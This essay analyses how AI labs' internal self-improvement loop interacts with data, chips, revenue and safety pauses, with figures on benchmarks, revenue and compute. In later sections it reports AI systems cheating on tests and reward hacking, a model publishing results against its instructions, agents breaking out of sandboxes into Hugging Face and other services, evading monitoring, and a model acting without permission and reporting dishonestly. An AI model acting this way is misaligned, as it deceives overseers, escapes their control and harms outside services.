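In-house use is also weak evidence of what anyone would pay. The median OpenAI researcher may use $600 worth of AI a day, but a law firm has to decide whether the same work is worth $600 of its own money. Even sales are an imperfect measure of value. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments that measured how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. A lab could run such an experiment before launching a product, but it would still need participants from outside the lab.

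Some results take months to appear, no matter who tests the product. A program can pass every test today and turn out next year to be almost impossible to change. A school that uses an AI tutor has to wait for the exams to learn whether it helped. More staff or faster agents can't shorten these delays unless the lab finds an early sign that reliably predicts the final result.

### Where a lab needs data from outside

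Labs have long trained models on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues say that if present trends continue, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that outperforms them.

In mathematics and coding, testing inside the lab can already replace some outside use. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the lab trains the model on the results. The model can keep learning without a customer or a human expert, provided the checks are sound. How far this works in other fields depends on how quickly and reliably the lab can find out whether an answer was right.

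| Field | What shows whether an answer is right | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a program that checks proofs | seconds or minutes |
| Coding on a well-defined task | automatic tests | minutes |
| AI training methods | a trial training run | minutes to months |
| Biology | a laboratory experiment or clinical trial | days to years |
| Business advice | what happens to the business | months or years |

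Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. A lab could still generate endless practice questions in biology, but if its own model also wrote the answers, training on them might only reinforce the model's mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and Ho and colleagues, who think most improvements in algorithms get more out of existing data. If Millidge is right, a lab can speed up the loop by automating the work of producing good data, but will struggle in fields where it can't automate this. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of internet text to bring a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about post-training, where AI could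 help design practice tasks and the software that marks them.

AI labs use their own systems to do AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and their agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Labs therefore need outside data least for AI research, the field that matters most to the internal self-improvement loop.

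### How research could speed up without the economy

Because of this difference, a lab's research could accelerate while most of its customers noticed little. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the internal loop runs only through narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and not through the broad capabilities that raise economic output. If total feedback through the narrow capabilities is above one, algorithmic efficiency accelerates even when broad capabilities hardly improve.

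Broad capabilities have to meet a different condition:

total feedback + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The change in pass-through is the percentage by which pass-through rises or falls with each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. If pass-through falls fast enough, broad capabilities improve more slowly even as algorithmic efficiency improves faster.

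Suppose total feedback is 1.2 and the change in pass-through is −0.3. Their sum is 0.9, just below the threshold. The table shows what happens as efficiency improves, with every starting value set to one.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
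| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

By the last row, the lab's algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but its models are getting better at other work only half as fast. The lab would see both changes only if it looked at its customers as well as its own research.

Pass-through could fall because a larger model trained in the usual way may be enough to beat people at improving algorithms, while other kinds of work lack the necessary data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But there would probably still be some effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and coding, and perhaps computational chemistry that leads to new materials, while messier fields lag behind.

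Progress on a narrow task can also be useful elsewhere. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 a contributor cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Developers have since used Muon to train much larger, general-purpose models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

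Muon spread beyond the contest because it works on many models. A setting that suits only one small model would not have. The rest of the economy's gains from automated research therefore depend partly on whether agents find general methods or adjustments to a single program. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham give several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including limited data and skills that are useful only for research. They don't find the evidence for either of these overwhelming.

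### When the test is wrong

A lab that relies on its own tests can make its models worse without noticing. Suppose it compares two training methods on a benchmark of 100 coding tasks, 30 of which have faulty tests that reject correct work. The first method produces a model that solves 42 of the 70 sound tasks and fails all the faulty ones. The second produces a model that solves 35 of the sound tasks but passes 27 of the faulty ones, because it has seen the answers or learned to exploit the tests. The lab sees scores of 42 and 62, so it chooses the second model, which is worse at programming, and uses it to help build the next one.

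OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. OpenAI warns that such flaws can affect research priorities and safety decisions.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only months earlier as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the older benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests lower the scores while exposure in training raises them, so a lab can't correct the scores by adding or subtracting a few points.

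Even a sound test may cover only part of the job. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 code changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR estimates that they would have refused to merge about half of the changes. Some of these were badly written or broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem.

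That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68 per cent of them. The agents had just one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

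A lab's own engineers could have found most of these faults, so this failure doesn't show that a lab needs customers to find them. The lab does need people with enough time to read the code, which is hard to ensure when agents write several times as much of it.

Cheating can distort a measurement even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often exploited flaws in the tests or broke the rules instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

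| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The same test runs produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them robust. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. A lab that counted every pass as a success might announce a breakthrough. If it also trained its next model to maximise the same score, it would teach that model to cheat.

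OpenAI detected misconduct by the model when it monitored in-house use. METR found this reassuring, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults.

### Why AI research may be easier to check

AI research may suffer less from bad tests than other work because labs can compare training methods by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If two models train on the same data and chips for the same time, the one with the lower loss on text it hasn't seen probably had the better training method. The lab can measure this without customers, and an agent can't change the result with a fluent explanation.

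In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, and the fastest method wins. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

The same check is much more expensive at full size. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power to learn whether a pretraining method helps a frontier model. Small trial runs cost less but can mislead. The loss also measures only part of what a lab wants from a model, since a model can get better at predicting text and still give a patient bad advice.

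Random variation causes errors even in small tests that need little computing power. Suppose measured training times vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. The luckiest will appear about 1.25 per cent faster on average. If the agent keeps the best result from each round without retesting it, it will report steady progress even though nothing has improved. Running the winner again would reveal most of the error, but would use more computing power.

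The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11 per cent. Karpathy said all the adjustments were real, but according to Cunningham and Shetty, they included changes to the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. A lucky seed can improve one result, but there is no reason to expect it to help the next model.

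### The apples within reach

Agents may find many real improvements and still run out of easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. A person is slower but can reach them all. Their model gives the share of apples left on the tree:

apples left = *q* × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × e^(−*h*)

Here *q* is the share of apples that the robot can reach. The person's search effort is *h* and the robot's is *a*. Each equals the money spent multiplied by a constant that measures how quickly the searcher finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can.

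Suppose there are 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. Each round, it picks 90 per cent of the apples still within its reach. The person picks 20 per cent of all the remaining apples in a round that costs the same.

| Rounds | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 36 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 59.0 |

The robot does as much in its first round as the person does in two, but a second round adds only 3.6 apples, so running an agent twice doesn't give a lab twice the benefit. The lab should use the robot first and pay the person once another dollar spent on the robot would yield fewer apples than a dollar spent on the person. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026, agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work before they got stuck.

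In most models of self-improvement, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress, but in the apple-picking model each new AI brings a jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until the next AI can reach higher apples. If labs release new AIs often enough, the jumps together look like a smooth acceleration. The simple formula leaves out that human discoveries can also bring more apples within the agents' reach.

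The loop could still sustain itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's time horizon. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the agents can find now. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find plenty in prompts and harnesses, where they can test ideas with few resources, and fewer in pretraining.

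### What the agents found in NanoGPT

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to measure how soon agents run out of improvements. It first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements had together taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster. From this and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

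METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing power and their own running costs, and let them work for up to five days. It compared them by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement and below which the agent achieves more.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the programs again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. METR estimates that $10,000 spent on people would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

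Even with a clear target, the agents found ways to meet it that would be of little use elsewhere. One stopped updating part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which the speedrun's maintainer rejected as too brittle. He would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas, but the ones he would have accepted accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the gain in speed. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", which would help less on other models.

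The horizons depend heavily on the estimate for human work. If people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120; at $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR probably underestimates the human cost. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours METR counted for an average contribution.

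The test may also have been unusually hard for agents. The starting program already included some improvements found by other AI agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. Experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs, and METR thinks its software used them inefficiently. The human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' best results much, because the agents' progress had largely levelled off.

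The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which may waste less effort on dead ends. METR also tested only agents working alone. A researcher who chose the ideas and left the experiments to an agent might find improvements that neither would find alone, but METR has not yet measured how much such a pair could achieve.

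## How fast money, chips and power feed back

A lab can find many of a model's faults without customers, but it still needs chips. The outside loop is complete only when money from customers or investors has paid for a larger training run.

### Following one dollar

Customers can't spend more on a better model until the lab releases it. Even a limited group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff did. Customers then need time to find uses for a model. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task.

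Much of that use brings in little money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users.

The labs' own staff adopt new tools faster. Nearly 98 per cent of OpenAI's employees now use its coding agent, Codex, up from about 40 per cent in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The figure comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex, but a rapid switch is plausible because employees don't have to negotiate a contract or get a regulator's approval.

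A large part of revenue goes to computing power. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 59 cents for each dollar of its roughly $17 billion in revenue. In 2025 the company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity, about $1.59 for each dollar of its $4.6 billion in revenue, so investors had to cover the difference.

How soon the 59 cents produces more computing power depends on what the lab buys. It can rent chips that are already running, as Anthropic did in the third quarter with $5 billion of short-term capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this cost significantly more than multiyear contracts. New chips take longer. Forethought allows many months for a factory to print a useful number, and labs order well ahead. 22V Research (2026), citing a September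 conference call by the chip company Broadcom, expects Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Broadcom therefore had between a few months' and a little over two years' notice of this demand.

The chips also need a building with enough power and cooling. Times vary widely between sites, but building a large data centre or getting a new grid connection commonly takes more than a year. Builders can work while the factory makes the chips, so the lab waits only for whichever takes longest.

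| Stage | Rough duration | How a lab can avoid the wait |
|---|---|---|
| From first staff use to first outside use | six weeks for Mythos Preview | release sooner |
| Growth in customers' use | months | raise money from investors in advance |
| Delivery of new chips | from a few months to over two years | rent existing chips |
| Data centre and grid connection | commonly more than a year | build before the chips arrive |
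| New chip factory | years | use spare capacity in existing factories |
| Training run | about three months | train for less time |

If no new factory has to be built, the dollar might take two or three years to complete the loop. A lab that uses investors' money to rent existing chips could start training immediately and have a new model in three or four months. But somebody else would otherwise have rented those chips, so the lab gets more computing power without adding to the world's total.

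### How fast the money is growing

Anthropic's revenue is easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. First-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to 47 per cent. Quarterly accounts in such filings are normally unaudited.

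The same filing includes a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, mostly because notes that Anthropic had sold to investors rose in value. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is a better guide to whether customers cover the company's costs. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and the expensive rented chips caused the swing to a loss.

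Large customers account for some of the growth. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with just over 950 a year earlier. About 250 had brought in at least $10 million.

The evidence for OpenAI's figures is weaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly figure to one unnamed person. Revenue rose nearly 50 per cent from the previous quarter and nearly threefold from a year earlier. Growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's projections.

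*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the revision of OpenAI's annual sales pace from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly to different accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic have also counted sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer paid Amazon $100 to use Claude, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and treat Amazon's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI would have recorded only $20 of a similar sale, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Growth rates within one company are therefore safer to use than comparisons of the two companies' totals, as long as the company hasn't changed its accounting method in between.

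The labs also differ in how much they depend on investors. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so customers covered a little under half of its operating costs. Anthropic's customers covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs.

But Anthropic also raises large sums from investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, compared with $33 billion from customers in the first nine months of the year. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If a company with that much money had to pay extra for short-term capacity,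 its immediate problem was probably a shortage of chips to rent, not of cash.

### Comparing the loops in the same units

Doubling times allow comparison of growth in software, chips and money, although they measure different things. Something that grows by a factor of *G* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2/ln *G* months.

| What is growing | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, common estimate | 3 times a year | 7.6 months |
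| World's AI computing capacity | 3.3 times a year | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 17 times in two years | 5.9 months |
| OpenAI's revenue, year to the third quarter of 2026 | nearly 3 times | nearly 8 months |
| Anthropic's revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.47 times in three months | 5.4 months |

OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

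At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Dividing OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents by those shares gives a world total of 11 to 17 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of that total.

On these central estimates, the computing power of chips has grown about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. A lab whose training compute grew 3.3-fold in a year while its algorithms became three times as efficient would have about ten times as much effective training compute.

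Algorithms and chips have similar estimated doubling times, but the estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold efficiency gain for matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. At the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Gundlach's team found in small training runs, efficiency would double only every 20 months, and chips would matter far more. At Ho's broad estimate of tenfold a year, it would double every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as chips. We therefore can't tell from past growth which loop has contributed more, let alone which could speed up.

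### How a slow loop can grow quickly

Computing capacity can double every seven months even though each dollar invested takes years to return and be reinvested, because companies make new investments before earlier ones have paid off. Similarly, a forester whose trees take 30 years to grow can cut twice as many this year as last if someone planted twice as many 30 years ago as 31 years ago, but planting more today won't increase this year's harvest.

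Chip orders work much the same way. For the stock of chips to keep growing 3.3-fold a year when delivery takes two years, orders placed now have to be about 11 times this year's deliveries (3.3²). Nobody has earned the money for those chips yet, so the orders depend on a guess about demand in two years.

A wrong guess about demand quickly becomes expensive. If demand only doubled each year while chips kept growing 3.3-fold, capacity would be about 2.7 times demand after two years. Amodei described this danger when he refused to assume another year of tenfold growth. OpenAI's recent shortfall of nearly 20 per cent is much smaller, but it shows that even a lab's own near-term forecast can be well off.

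A sudden software breakthrough inside a lab could make each chip far more valuable within a month. The lab might then want ten times as many chips, but most of those due in the next year would already have buyers. It could outbid those buyers, but that would help the lab without helping AI developers as a whole.

Bidding can work for only so long. A lab with an eighth of the world's AI computing power, about OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, would have every AI chip in the world in a little under two years if its computing power grew tenfold a year while the world's grew 3.3-fold. If all the leading labs grew at that rate and together started with half of the world's computing power, they would have it all in seven or eight months. Prices would rise steeply long before that, and the companies that already owned the chips might refuse to sell. But two years would be more than enough time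 for one lab's tenfold growth to matter.

### Sell the model or use it in-house

The internal and outside loops compete for the same chips. A chip serving a customer can't train a model or run a researcher's agent at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024.

Research can get more chips even as its share of them falls. If research had 70 per cent of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, the amount available for it would have roughly tripled in 2025, while the amount serving users would have grown about sevenfold.

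Labs are also using more of their research chips to run agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), the share of research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it reached 10 per cent.

Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold. The difference may be because the company was using larger models that need more computation per token, or because the two figures cover different groups of staff. OpenAI warns that neither figure measures research progress. But they show that agents went from using a negligible share of research chips to using enough that managers have to plan for it.

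Letting a researcher use chips that would otherwise sit idle costs a lab little more than the electricity, but if customers are waiting, the lab also gives up a sale. At the prices outside developers pay, OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of AI a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A heavy user at $7,000 a day would reach $1.75 million. OpenAI would lose that much revenue only if it had no spare capacity and customers would have bought everything the researchers used.

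A simple example shows why a lab might sell its model even if it cared only about research. Two labs each have 100 chips. Each chip that serves customers earns enough to buy three new ones by the following year, when both labs divide their chips equally between customers and research. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Lab that sells more | Lab that uses more in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers in year one | 50 | 30 |
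| Chips for research in year one | 50 | 70 |
| New chips bought for year two | 150 | 90 |
| Chips for research in year two | 125 | 95 |

The lab that keeps more chips for its own research has 40 per cent more research chips in the first year and 24 per cent fewer in the second. To make up for the second-year shortfall, its extra research has to make its software about a third more efficient than the other lab's (125/95 = 1.32). Selling is better if the internal loop is weak, but keeping the chips for research looks better if the loop is strong or if new chips take three years to arrive instead of one.

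The answer would change if investors were willing to buy 150 new chips for either lab, because the second lab would then have more chips for research in year one and just as many in year two. OpenAI is closer to this position than Anthropic, because investors cover more than half of OpenAI's operating costs. But investors also look at sales when they value a lab, so a lab that sold much less would have to persuade them that its hidden progress was real.

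A lab's customers can include its rivals, some of which train their own systems on the answers they get from the lab's model. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic has been trying to limit it. Selling a rival access to a model can therefore earn a lab money while helping the rival catch up.

Managers can't move every chip between serving customers and running experiments. Both labs offer models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI points out that a lab may not control the chips behind those services. A lab might therefore earn revenue from chips it can never use for experiments.

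AI research can also free up chips by making customers cheaper to serve. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels that run its models in production. These rewrites and the model's broader kernel improvements cut the cost of serving users by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small draft model that proposes words for the main model to check, and the resulting changes raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 per cent.

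If serving costs fall by 20 per cent, the same chips can handle 25 per cent more use. The world's computing capacity takes a little over two months to grow by that much. Alternatively, a lab with half its chips serving customers could move a fifth of those to research, which would then have 20 per cent more chips. This helps both loops without requiring a new factory. But OpenAI said in the same article that demand was growing faster than capacity, so customers may well have used most of what it saved.

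Anthropic appears to treat self-improvement as part of its business plan rather than an alternative to sales. On thezvi's reading of the share filing, "closing the loop" is the core of that plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, Anthropic's investors are paying for the outside loop partly in the hope that the internal one speeds up.

### What could run short

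Power is one possible limit. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI is based on 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which it compares to the average use of about 1.5 million American homes. 22V Research expects Anthropic to need 10 gigawatts in 2028, which would be equivalent to nearly 8 million homes. A utility would need new equipment to supply that much.

A new data centre also needs memory chips, electrical transformers and permission to build, and more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. If a town turns down the project after the chips arrive, the owner has to find another site with power. If an AI designed a chip twice as good, each gigawatt would provide more computing power, but the factory would still have to make the new chips.

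Cunningham and colleagues list capital and overall economic growth as further possible limits on computing power. As an example of the sums involved, Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion running until 2045, almost all for computing capacity and infrastructure. Cloud contracts make up around $450 billion of this, spread over seven to ten years. Anthropic can't cancel most of them, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

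Anthropic's cloud contracts alone will cost an average of $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion when annualized. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) therefore concludes that the company must increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

The answer depends heavily on revenue growth over the next few quarters. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2027, compared with $99 billion at 10 per cent a quarter. The lower rate would still be strong growth for most companies, but chips have been ordered for a much larger business.

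Lenders have noticed the risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi reports that its junior debt trades at a yield of about 8.5 per cent. At that rate, a dollar spent on chips has to bring back about $1.18 after two years. A business that doubles in months can easily earn that, but one that has stopped growing would find it hard. The interest rate matters less than whether lenders and shareholders will keep providing money at all.

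Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, discusses OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the company hasn't filed publicly but which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and took in $13 billion in revenue. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. If such an investor lost confidence in a lab, the lab could lose money and chips at the same time.

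Even then, computing power would keep growing for a while. If disappointing sales led the labs to order less today, factories would still deliver much of what they had already ordered for 2027, and the shortage would appear a year or two later. Until then, a lab could have more chips for research, because fewer customers would be using them.

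## Pauses, safety checks and laws that slow the loop

A lab can choose to slow down because it doubts that a model is safe to train or use, or a government can require it to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work for safety reasons in 2026. How much this slowed the internal loop depends on which stage they stopped and for how long.

### Where a check can sit

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before the company's staff can use it for practical work, and another before customers can use it. A lab can also check its plans before training starts, or check the model during training.

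| Place of the check | What waits | Internal loop | Outside loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | the whole next model | slower | slower |
| During training | the run, or the risky part of it | slower | slower |
| Before internal deployment | staff and agents, who keep using the old model | slower | usually slower |
| Before release | customers | keeps running | slower |

The last row matters most for policy. If Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview in-house for six months instead of six weeks, the model could have spent that time helping to build its successor. Anthropic would have earned less and could have bought fewer chips later, but in the meantime it could have done research on the chips that would have served the model's customers.

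OpenAI cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went ahead without the user's permission. But OpenAI kept the base model, and hoped to put it through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it.

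### Why the same check costs a fast loop more

Suppose every new model needs a two-week check before staff can use it, and nobody can do useful work on the next model in the meantime.

| Length of a cycle without the check | Cycles a year without it | Cycles a year with it | Cycles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 2 | 1.9 | 7 per cent |
| 13 weeks | 4 | 3.5 | 13 per cent |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 8.7 | 33 per cent |
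| 1 week | 52 | 17.3 | 67 per cent |

The check would barely slow a lab that takes half a year over each model, but a lab with a four-week cycle would complete a third fewer cycles. If each cycle made its models 30 per cent better, their improvement over a year would fall from about 30-fold to about 10-fold. A check with a fixed minimum length would also set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument rules out a singularity.

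The loss is smaller than the table shows if the lab can keep working during the check, for example by running small experiments for the next model. Some checks are also much shorter, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted the internal loop at least three times in 2026. The first of these pauses affected a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions during limited use by staff. In one case it published its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before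 it described the episode on 20 July, but did not say how long the pause lasted.

The model published an improved training method for the NanoGPT speedrun. Other contestants saw it before OpenAI took it down. Several later records used it, as did an entry by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source. OpenAI's failure to contain its model therefore gave a rival's model a method to build on, a small example of the learning between labs that Burtsev describes.

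A much more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated with each other, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

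OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

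During the same weeks, OpenAI was deciding how to release GPT-6 Astra, and on 7 August it announced that it would slow the release because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own releases over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

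The broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference (running trained models) for its frontier models, so the pause affected the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Both resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

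For part of those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and escaped. OpenAI repaired the flaws, then resumed training without internet access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's systems and found, among other weaknesses, a way for agents to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

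### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began making smaller interruptions before the summer's incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model was learning to reward hack (earn a reward without doing the task). In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the practice tasks and the software that marks them) for roughly a month. Over 10 per cent of the environments turned out to have problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

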